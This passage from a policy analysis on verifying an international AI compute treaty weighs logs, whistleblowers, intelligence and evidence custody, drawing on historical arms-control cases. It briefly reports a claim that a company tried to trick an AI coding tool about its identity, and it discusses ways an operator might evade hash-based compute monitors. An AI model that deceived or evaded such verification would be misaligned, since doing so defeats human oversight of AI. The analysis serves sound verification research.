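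Passing the test would show only that the logged run was genuine. Suppose State B produces a log for a new 50-billion-parameter model that the developer trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in March. The run took about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the ceiling. 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish it in less than two days, leaving about 29 days, enough for eight illegal runs. The contractor might have seen the legal run, but the log cannot rule out illegal runs unless State B also accounts for the remaining chip time.

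The log could also help to prove a different breach. If State B had allowed the run without the advance approval or the declared facility that the draft agreement requires, it would be admitting to that breach in defending itself against the original charge.

### Giving the accused state a chance to answer

The last test is to show the document to the accused state and ask for an explanation. State B might produce a resale contract for the 8,000 chips, or identify a mistake in the record that outsiders would have missed. It might also confirm part of the record but dispute what it means.

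Iran did the last of these in a dispute that lasted about ten years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recounts that an opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear activities in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations. From 2005, the United States and later other governments showed the agency papers that appeared to come from a nuclear weapons programme. The papers described what the agency called the "alleged studies", which covered uranium processing, high-explosive tests and the redesign of a missile warhead to carry a new payload.

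The papers were at first closer to attributed claims than to documented ones, because the governments that supplied them kept the papers' origin secret. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals. The complaint had merit, because the agency held some of the material only in electronic form and the governments did not let it give Iran copies of everything. Iran nevertheless sent a reply of more than 100 pages in 2008. Iran accepted that some of the information was accurate but said that the work had been for civilian purposes or conventional weapons.

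The agency then looked for support in other sources, and by 2011 it had information from more than ten countries, as well as its own interviews, satellite images and research into Iran's purchases. It found the material broadly consistent about the technical work, the people involved and the dates, and judged it credible overall. Iran acknowledged developing a type of fast detonator described in the papers and supplied a conference paper on it by two Iranian researchers. The agency also confirmed that two workshops named in the papers existed.

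This corroboration had limits. Some of the governments may have got their information from the same leak. The detonators also have uses outside nuclear weapons, so Iran's admission supported the papers' description of the work more than that of its purpose.

In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. It had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. The agency reached these conclusions without certifying every page of the disputed papers. Its board closed the matter that month.

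A treaty body will sometimes receive similar documents from governments that want to protect a source. It could use them to decide where to look and what to ask. But it should not base a finding of non-compliance on them unless the accused state can see at least an edited copy, or the body can prove the same facts with evidence that the state has had a chance to answer.

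## Weighing statements from whistleblowers, officials and intelligence services

In the hypothetical case, the contractor's statement is the only evidence that a training run took place in State B's building, and State B controls the logs. A treaty body in this position depends on what people tell it, so it has to decide how far to believe them.

### The speaker and the accused

Investigators should ask separately who is making a statement and whose conduct it describes. The word "attribution" is used for both. The contractor's account is an attributed claim because the treaty body knows who the contractor is. International lawyers, however, use "attribution" to refer to whether an act counts as the act of a state. The contractor may be right that a large run took place and not know whether State B's government ordered it or even knew about it.

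Officials often pass on what somebody else saw. If State A's foreign minister accuses State B, the minister's knowledge comes from an analyst, an agent or an intercepted call. The file should therefore record the speaker, the original source, and the person or company accused.

The treaty body needs to know a source's name to check whether the person ever worked in the building, has been paid, or is also the source of a second report that seems to confirm the first. The public does not need the name, and publishing it could put the source in prison. The body can share the name with only two or three officials and give everyone else a description, such as "a person who worked at the site for most of March".

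State B still needs to know what allegation it is answering. The substance of the account is usually enough, but sometimes it identifies the source. If only five people have entered the server room, a description of the room narrows the search to those five. Investigators should ask the source beforehand which details could identify them. If they cannot disclose the substance safely, they should use the account only to look for other evidence.

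### Five tests for a statement

A contractor's statement that training software was running carries more weight if the contractor saw it than if someone else mentioned it. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about different violations. Builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants could all reveal a hidden data centre. Far fewer people could reveal the illegal use of a declared one, mainly the engineers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, and anyone who helped to deceive the monitors. A contractor who installed cooling pipes can give good evidence about the number of racks, but only poor evidence about the size of a training run.

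The most useful details in a statement are those that investigators did not already know and can verify, such as the name of a network supplier or the date of a power failure. A long, vivid account is worth little until someone has checked parts of it.

The contractor may have lost the job in a quarrel, or may want asylum in State A. Either could be a motive to lie, which is a reason to seek more corroboration. But neither would make the account false, and people who still have a job to lose are less likely to talk. A statement that harms the speaker, such as an engineer's admission of having run the training, deserves more weight.

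A source's account should be consistent each time it is told, and with the physical evidence. The UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention has decided more than 1,600 cases since 1991, largely on competing accounts from prisoners' representatives and governments. According to *The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention's Treatment of Evidence*, the group accepts an account as consistent or detailed when the source supplies corroborating evidence, several complainants agree on nearly every important point, outside reports support the claim, or the group has found similar abuses in the past. Relying on past findings would be risky under a compute treaty, because a state that once cheated would find it harder to clear itself of a false charge. Near-perfect agreement can also mean that witnesses rehearsed together, so investigators should interview them separately.

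Two reports that come from the same person, document or intercepted call are not independent and count as one piece of evidence. Investigators who don't know the sources cannot rule out a shared origin.

Once a complainant has made a plausible case, the Working Group also requires the government to give a detailed and substantiated account of what it did. A bare assertion that it followed the law is not enough. If the government disputes a credible claim but ignores points that it ought to know about, the group usually accepts the complainant's version. State B likewise ought to know what its data centres were doing in March. But the Working Group only makes recommendations, whereas a finding under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues can lead to sanctions or force, so an evasive answer would be a better reason to inspect State B than to find it non-compliant.

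### Curveball and the Iraqi mobile laboratories

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, applied for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on his story. American officials knew him by the codename Curveball. The Germans would not let them question him, and the one American who met him before the Iraq War had doubts afterwards.

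On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He cited an eyewitness (Curveball) and three other human sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned nine months earlier that one of the three, an Iraqi major, was a fabricator, but the speech still included his claim. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all American intelligence on mobile laboratories had come from Curveball.

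Curveball's account was detailed, but some of the details conflicted with other evidence. He said trucks drove through a particular warehouse, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Analysts suggested the wall might be temporary or a deception. UN inspectors visited the site days after Powell's speech and found the wall but no sign of biological weapons work. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started on the secret project. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

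The Germans knew who Curveball was, but the people who relied on him could not question him or look into his past. The analysts made an equally serious mistake when they treated the wall as evidence of concealment. If investigators explain every contradiction this way, no observation can count in the accused state's favour. Before investigators check a detail, they should write down what result would make them doubt the source.

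The error could also have been corrected before the war. Inspectors needed only one visit to see the wall, while Washington had relied on repeated reports from the same man.

### Protecting whistleblowers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give whistleblowers unusually strong protection. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith with credible information, as well as relatives and close associates put at risk by the report. States would have to prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, travel bans and other retaliation. Contract clauses forbidding such reports would be void. States would also offer asylum, safe-conduct papers and secure transit. Mistreating a whistleblower or leaking a protected name would itself breach the treaty.

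Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the inspection agreements under it would protect informants from retaliation by their government. They left cash rewards for informants out of their draft, noting that rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

However, the draft undermines all this by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret Chinese training run, the report would go to the Chinese government, and an American engineer's report would likewise go to the US government. The draft's rules on whistleblowers allow a name to be disclosed only when strictly necessary, but its clause on sharing information has no exception for names. The treaty should state that protecting sources takes priority, and should let the technical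 body withhold any detail that could identify one.

A whistleblower must also be able to reach the treaty body. Encrypted messages are little help if the state has compromised the person's computer or their desk is under a camera. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something.

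Interviewing every contributor to a single model would be practical. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. At half an hour each, four interviewers could interview all 287 GPT-4 contributors in a working week. Interviewing everyone at a chip maker with 100,000 employees would be much harder.

Staff who know of no violation can still help. In another of Baker and colleagues' proposals, an employee reads the employer's declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both the inspectors and the company's representative. An engineer who spent March working on a large model would notice if the declaration for March listed only small ones. The inspectors would learn that something was wrong without seeing the company's code.

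Baker and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers only after their reports are independently confirmed, to discourage false ones. As an example of large rewards, they cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, at 10% to 30% of the fines their tips helped secure.

### Interviewing people who have not come forward

Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors conduct interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. They think states could set up such a programme in less than a year. Baker and colleagues also favour interviews, since a group of people who have agreed to lie may struggle to do it convincingly. They would restrict the questions to an agreed list so that inspectors could not use them to seek trade secrets. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

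The draft treaty would have the United States and China interview researchers, but it lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret project in front of an official from the government running it. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq in early 2003, when scientists refused to speak without an Iraqi official present, even though the Security Council had authorised private interviews. A better safeguard would be to record the interview and have the treaty body keep the recording sealed unless somebody complains about the interviewer.

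Interviews will not reliably expose a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues note that a government could restrict a violation to a few vetted people and watch them closely, and that AI systems may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. One possible remedy they mention is to require that AI systems that do engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

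### Intelligence from governments

Treaty bodies depend on national intelligence services because they have no comparable service of their own. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA often learned of nuclear violations from governments. States have spent decades building spy agencies and would not want an international organisation to build one that could spy on them all.

This dependence can work well when the body has evidence of its own. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then provided satellite images of two suspected waste sites, which the agency's board saw in February 1993. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images showed the inspectors where to look, but the agency's own measurements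 had already given them reason to think the declaration was wrong.

Governments withhold the basis of their intelligence because revealing it can destroy the source. The accused can learn from an intercepted conversation which line to stop using, and from a sharp photograph how much a satellite can see. Intelligence partners usually follow the "third party rule", under which nobody passes on shared material without permission from the service that supplied it. Scher and colleagues cite the rule as a model for protecting secrets, but under their unfiltered-sharing clause, the technical body would pass any American intelligence about a Chinese data centre directly to China. Both countries would therefore withhold their best material. A treaty must let the supplier decide who else sees such material if the technical body is to receive it.

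State A shared only its conclusion, which it holds with "high confidence". A treaty body that does not know how State A uses that phrase cannot even tell how likely State A thinks the breach is. In American intelligence reports, for example, confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and analysts state the probability of the event separately.

It can still do several things with such an assessment:

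- Ask State A what else should be true if the assessment is correct, such as a delivery of cooling equipment in February, and look for it.
- Send written questions for State A to put to its source, including some to which the investigators already know the answer.
- Have two or three trusted staff read the original material on State A's premises and report only whether it supports the conclusion.
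- Ask other governments what they know, and whether they learned it from State A.

If State A refuses all of these, the assessment can guide the investigation but should carry no weight in a finding, however much the treaty body trusts State A.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia of breaking it and released the details in stages.

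| Date | What the United States disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Raised its concern with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | Publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, without naming it |
| April 2017 | Said it had given Russia the names of companies involved, the designator of the launcher vehicle and the coordinates of tests |
| November 2017 | Named the missile as the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Explained how it thought Russia had hidden the missile's range |

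According to the November 2018 explanation, Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant for ground launch. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they showed a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia at first denied knowing which missile the Americans meant. After they named it, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said it was an upgrade of an older missile and could fly no further than 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign military officials near Moscow. The United States stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not prove a missile's range. Russia made accusations of its own, notably that American missile-defence launchers in Romania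 could fire banned cruise missiles.

Disclosing the evidence in stages helped the United States protect its sources and test Russia's answers. Once Russia had the test coordinates and the missile's name, a general denial was no longer convincing. But the United States took more than five years to give a clear public explanation. It never published the tracking data for the long flights, so outsiders had to trust its account of how far the missile flew, which was the most important fact. The treaty's right to inspect had expired in 2001. NATO allies formally backed the finding in December 2018, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the missile's existence and introduction from its own intelligence. That was stronger evidence than another endorsement of the American assessment.

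The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to accuse it, but others can check wreckage and a flight path much more easily than a secret intelligence report.

A government that accuses a rival of illegal training could present its case in a similar order, but much faster. It might give the building's location privately in the first week, the dates and chip numbers in the second, and its explanation of the concealment soon after. The location should come early because State B cannot show that a building is compliant without knowing which building is under suspicion.

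### When a company's act becomes the state's breach

Suppose the treaty body believes the contractor, and a private company did train a banned model in March. Whether State B is responsible depends on further facts. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. The main exceptions are below.

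| Basis for treating the act as the state's | What State A would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The actor was part of the state, such as a ministry or military unit | Who carried out the run; exceeding orders is no defence for the state if they acted in an official capacity |
| The law gave the company public powers, and it was using them | That the training was part of those powers, and not ordinary business |
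| The state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct | An order for the run, or control over it |
| The state later adopted the conduct as its own | More than praise or approval after the event |

Owning or funding a company is not enough to make a state legally responsible for what the company does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court applied the same test in the Bosnian Genocide case. A subsidy for State B's company, or a general instruction to catch up with foreign rivals, would probably fail this test.

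States less often become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as their own. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But it treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to maintain it.

A treaty can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring states to prevent private violations, as the draft does for training runs and banned research, so that nobody has to prove the company acted for the government.

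The parties could still dispute what the word "prevent" requires. In the Bosnian case, the court held that the duty to prevent genocide requires states to use all means reasonably available, not to guarantee success. State B could argue by analogy that it met its duty by passing a strict law and inspecting its data centres, even though it missed one. State A would then need evidence of what State B knew or should have known. An official permit for a 12 MW power connection would help. So would an old clarification request about the same building, because State B could not claim ignorance of the problem after receiving it. If the negotiators want states to answer for every illegal run, even when they took reasonable care, they should say so in the treaty.

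### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is common, but American developers' terms of use restrict it.

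The White House had made a similar charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the September document, the agencies are much more specific. They accuse DeepSeek of organised campaigns since late 2024 and list twelve American models it allegedly used. Moonshot AI allegedly took data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2. The agencies also accuse Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing that it was a MiniMax product. According to Stan's summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. The companies supposedly hid their requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around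 American developers' geographic restrictions.

Somebody could check these details, which makes the accusation far better than a bare statement of confidence. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, sample messages or explanation of how the agencies traced the traffic to each company. The only footnote in the DeepSeek entry concerns the company's published training costs. The best evidence is probably in the American developers' logs, which would show when each account sent its requests, what they contained and who paid.

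Some of the dates conflict. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek published updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one entry or given the wrong end date. A treaty body should have the error corrected before asking DeepSeek to respond, though the error does not show that the company is innocent.

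Many others have made similar accusations. Just Security, a law and policy journal, recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems in 2024, and that Google has reported similar attempts against Gemini. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026. Fudan University notes that Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through an industry group. Later statements from these companies may therefore rest partly on the same data, which the agencies may also have used. The companies also compete with the developers they accuse. Investigators could look for independent evidence in the models themselves. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests comparing the linguistic patterns of the original and the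 suspected copy. A resemblance would be weaker evidence than the logs, because the internet contains a lot of chatbot output that any developer might collect by accident.

The case against the Chinese state is weaker than the case against the companies. The agencies write that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it. Under the International Law Commission's articles, neither awareness nor tacit encouragement would make the companies' conduct an act of the state, although awareness would matter a great deal if China had promised to prevent distillation.

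It had made no such promise, because no treaty governed the matter. The alleged violations were mainly of companies' terms of use, which are not obligations between states. Even a compute treaty might not cover them, since a limit on training FLOP restricts the size of a training run, not the origin of its data.

The Chinese government replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the charges unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the commerce ministry's response. The ministry said that the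 allegations had no factual or legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

The commerce ministry replied that the allegations are false and that distillation is normal and legal. A treaty body would have to separate these two defences. The second may well be right under international law, but it does not rebut the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. By the standard of the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a general denial would not be enough once the accuser had made a plausible case. China could reasonably respond that the agencies had not yet shown their evidence.

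In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that accusations against states over wrongful cyber activity "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an activity to a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. The General Assembly called on states to follow the group's report, but the principle is not binding, and the group did not say how much evidence would be enough. American and British government lawyers have since argued that international law does not require a state to publish the evidence behind such an accusation.

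A compute treaty could require an accusing government to show the treaty body its evidence within a fixed time and to tell the accused state enough to respond. The government would not have to publish the evidence. If it refused to share the evidence on these terms, the treaty body could still investigate, but it would record the accusation as an unresolved suspicion.

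## Keeping evidence intact from capture to analysis

An accused state can object that somebody altered the evidence against it, mixed it up with something else or produced it after the event. The usual answer is a chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and how they prevented tampering. Chemical weapons inspectors have detailed rules for this, and researchers are designing a digital equivalent for data centres.

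### How inspectors handle a chemical sample

The main rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Combined with the OPCW's usual practice, they give roughly this sequence:

1. Staff of the inspected state or site take the sample at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch. Inspectors may take it themselves if the state agreed to this in advance.
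2. Analysts divide the sample, into eight portions according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. The state may keep some portions or take duplicates.
3. Where possible, inspectors test the sample on site, and the state may watch.
4. If they need outside analysis, inspectors seal the remaining portions and send them to at least two laboratories that the OPCW has approved.
5. The laboratories return whatever they don't use, and the final report describes their equipment and methods.

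When the accused state's staff take the sample in front of inspectors, neither side can easily claim later that the other planted something. The state also keeps a portion, which it can have another laboratory test if it thinks the inspectors' result is wrong.

Investigators also need control samples from places where the chemical should be absent. If a control tests positive, the chemical may have been in the area all along, or careless handling may have introduced it.

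In February 2024 the OPCW had 26 approved laboratories for environmental samples, in 21 countries, according to OPCW (2024). The laboratories must pass regular tests of both chemistry and chain of custody, and one that fails can lose its approval. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories work on which case (OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains the system). Before 2013 the network had practised for years on test samples but had never received a sample from a real case. A compute treaty's analysts would need similar practice before their first accusation.

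### Two gas grenades in Ukraine

Inspectors often arrive after somebody else has collected the evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes such a case. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near Mariivka shot at an approaching drone, which crashed and caught fire. They reported finding two gas grenades with it. Ukrainian investigators collected seven samples the next day and filmed the collection with several cameras.

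The OPCW's team checked the Ukrainian seals, put each sample in a second sealed package and sent it to the OPCW's laboratory. Staff there opened the packages in front of Ukrainian observers and prepared two sets of portions. Two outside laboratories then independently analysed one set each. Both found CS, a tear gas that armies may not use as a weapon, in one grenade and in the plants beside it.

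The other results were less clear. In the second grenade, which had burned, both laboratories found chemicals that CS breaks down into, but only one found CS itself. In control samples taken about 15 metres away, the plants were clean, but one laboratory found a very low level of CS in the soil. The gas may have drifted there or been left over from an earlier incident, since the OPCW had already found CS at the same observation post. Either way, the soil sample could not serve as an uncontaminated control. The OPCW published these differences instead of averaging the results. Two laboratories can easily disagree about traces near the limit of what they can detect.

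The OPCW also corrects its mistakes openly. Five weeks after reporting on the earlier incident, it issued a formal correction (OPCW, 2025) because the report had listed only a breakdown product of CS in a soil sample where one laboratory had found CS itself.

The evidence from Mariivka was most vulnerable during the day before the Ukrainian investigators arrived, because a custody form cannot rule out that somebody staged the scene before the cameras started. The OPCW's team reduced this risk by interviewing six people and checking the times of the guards' photographs and messages. It concluded that the samples came from the place Ukraine had named and that the grenades contained CS or related chemicals, but it did not say who had sent the drone. In a similar case a few months earlier, the OPCW confirmed the chain of custody but stressed that it had not tried to identify the source of the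 chemical, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024).

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with toxins for use in war. He said tests on physical evidence had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. Two US government reports listed about 400 alleged attacks.

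No Western observer had seen any of the alleged yellow rain attacks. Refugees and soldiers handed in spotted leaves, bark and powder, often after walking for weeks to reach Thailand. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that Hmong fighters gave one sample of yellow powder to an American in a refugee camp, who passed it to a visiting ABC News crew. Another sample, which American officials labelled C-168-81, reached a laboratory seven months after the alleged attack.

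Almost all the positive results came from a single laboratory at the University of Minnesota. In sample C-168-81 it reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, the highest level in any sample. The US Army's laboratory at Edgewood and Britain's at Porton Down could have detected a few parts per million, but neither found any T-2 in its own portion of the sample. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts that the Army laboratory eventually tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes in any of them. Porton Down tested about 70 samples and a Swedish laboratory about 50, with the same result.

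Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination. The Minnesota laboratory had published more than 20 papers on work with much larger amounts of these toxins, and a trace left on equipment could have produced a false positive. Edgewood and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every test. The US government had said that control samples were clean, but a 1987 report by an analyst at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed positive results for 24 of 146 control subjects. The analyst concluded that the blood and urine tests could not be used as evidence of an attack.

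The spots turned out to be mostly pollen. A scientist at Porton Down saw this under a microscope in January 1982, more than two years after American officials received their first samples. Others later found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison lodge in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Many grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

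Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, recognised bee faeces from the description. In 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, flying too high for people to see easily. Chinese scientists had already found that bees caused an almost identical scare in 1976, when villagers thought aircraft had sprayed them with poison.

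Defenders of the accusation argued that the toxins had decayed before Edgewood and Porton Down tested the samples, most of which the Minnesota laboratory had never analysed. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment has shown them decaying under the two laboratories' storage conditions. Fast decay would also undermine the blood tests. In Army experiments on monkeys, the main breakdown product of T-2 was a useful sign of poisoning for only six hours, yet refugees from Laos usually gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

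A chemist at Rutgers University also reported trichothecenes in the ABC News powder, and both he and the Minnesota laboratory found them in tissue from a dead man in Cambodia. The toxins in the man's body may have come from mouldy food, because they were most concentrated in his stomach and gut. Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 Thai people who had not reported an attack.

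UN experts, whom Laos and Vietnam refused to admit, said in 1982 that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. University of Chicago's *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022) points out that the bees cannot account for similar reports from Afghanistan, where such flights are not known to occur. When Tucker wrote in 2001, the United States had not withdrawn its accusation about Southeast Asia. The evidence that the yellow spots were bee faeces is very strong. It is harder to show that nobody used any chemical weapon in years of fighting, though no one has produced good evidence of any beyond riot-control agents.

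Better custody alone would not have prevented the mistake. Sealing each leaf as soon as it fell would not have removed the bee faeces already on it or stopped a contaminated laboratory from finding poison. Critics of the tests said that nobody had properly protected the samples, divided them between independent laboratories or tested adequate controls at the same time. Dividing the samples would probably have exposed the problem before Haig spoke. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), a government scientist warned two weeks before the speech that publication would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests, but a senior State Department official overruled her.

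### Sealing digital evidence

Anyone can copy or edit a computer file without leaving physical signs of tampering. Investigators therefore use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the data. If someone changes a single character, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. In the Mariivka case, Ukraine gave the OPCW hashes for the files on more than a dozen memory cards, along with a custody form for each physical sample.

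A hash can only reveal changes made to data after the hash was calculated. If State B wrote a false training log in June and hashed it immediately, the hash would match the false log. A log can prove what happened in March only if somebody hashed it in March, on a device that State B could not manipulate, and sent the hash out of State B's control.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system to do this. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The proposal has two parties. The operator, perhaps acting with its government, runs the chips, and a rival state wants to check what they do. It would work like this:

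1. **Recording.** A network tap, a device that copies traffic as it passes through a cable, covers every permitted connection into and out of a group of AI servers. It calculates hashes of the traffic without interpreting the content.
2. **Sending the hashes.** The hashes, and nothing else, go to the rival state. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so that it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has not leaked any secrets. Both sides note when the hashes arrive.
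3. **Keeping the data.** The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes an index stating what the traffic in each group of hashes was, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
4. **Demanding samples.** At any later date, the rival state picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator feeds the data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own building.
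5. **Re-running the work.** Machines that the operator, the rival state and a third party each trust check the data against the hashes and repeat the original calculation. They also test whether the work followed the rules, for example whether it was inference or training.
6. **Comparing results.** If the machines agree, a very short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

The design borrows ideas from chemical inspections, including duplicate records and separate analyses. The OPCW takes charge of the samples it sends for analysis, but under this design the accused state keeps the evidence and the other side holds only the seal. The operator can therefore destroy its records, but it can't alter them without being detected when it has to produce them.

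A re-run normally produces small rounding differences. To remove them, Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the software, the exact model, how it was divided among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. With this information, other hardware could reproduce the rounding.

The rival state needs few samples to detect a violation. If a share p of the work breaks the rules and a check always exposes a violation it lands on, n random checks will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching violations that make up 1% of the work, and about 3,000 are enough for 0.1%. These numbers are the same for a data centre of any size. If a declared site with 8,000 H100s spent 3.6 days of March on an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP, the run would use about 12% of the month's chip time, and 25 checks spread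 randomly across the month's chip time would have roughly a 95% chance of finding it.

The proposal is a working paper written to invite criticism, and it does not explain how to install the equipment securely. Taps on the outside connections suit inference well, but chips that train a model together exchange most of their data over fast internal networks. Covering training would require taps on those networks or a boundary around the whole cluster. Guards and sensors would also have to stop the operator from sending data around the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. The system could not have recorded anything in the invented case, because State B never declared the building.

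Storing evidence for a long time is another burden. Cankaya notes that a US government rule, since withdrawn, required some federal agencies to keep full recordings of their network traffic for only 72 hours. An investigation might start months after the run in question, so a treaty would have to set a much longer period or require operators to keep enough information to reproduce the traffic.

### Three ways a check can fail

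| Result | What it proves | Possible causes | What follows in Cankaya's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or do not match the hash | The operator did not produce the record it was supposed to keep | Deletion, forgery, a broken disk | The operator has failed the check |
| The re-run gives a different output | Something in the operator's account or in the equipment is wrong | False settings in the records, a technical problem, undeclared work | Investigation |
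| The two sides' machines disagree | At least one machine is wrong | A fault, or tampering by either side | No result leaves the building, and an investigation begins |

Only missing or mismatched data count as an outright failure by the operator, because the operator alone was responsible for keeping the data. But even this does not prove an illegal training run. Elsewhere in the paper, Cankaya gives the example of a failed hash, which might come from cheating or from a cosmic ray flipping one bit. The treaty should therefore make record-keeping a separate obligation and require two copies on separate equipment, so that a single disk failure does not excuse missing data. The treaty body could then find that State B had broken the record-keeping rule while still investigating what the chips had done.

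A re-run that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because an engineer may have forgotten to record a software update, or the operator may have trained a banned model and reported the work as answering customers' questions.

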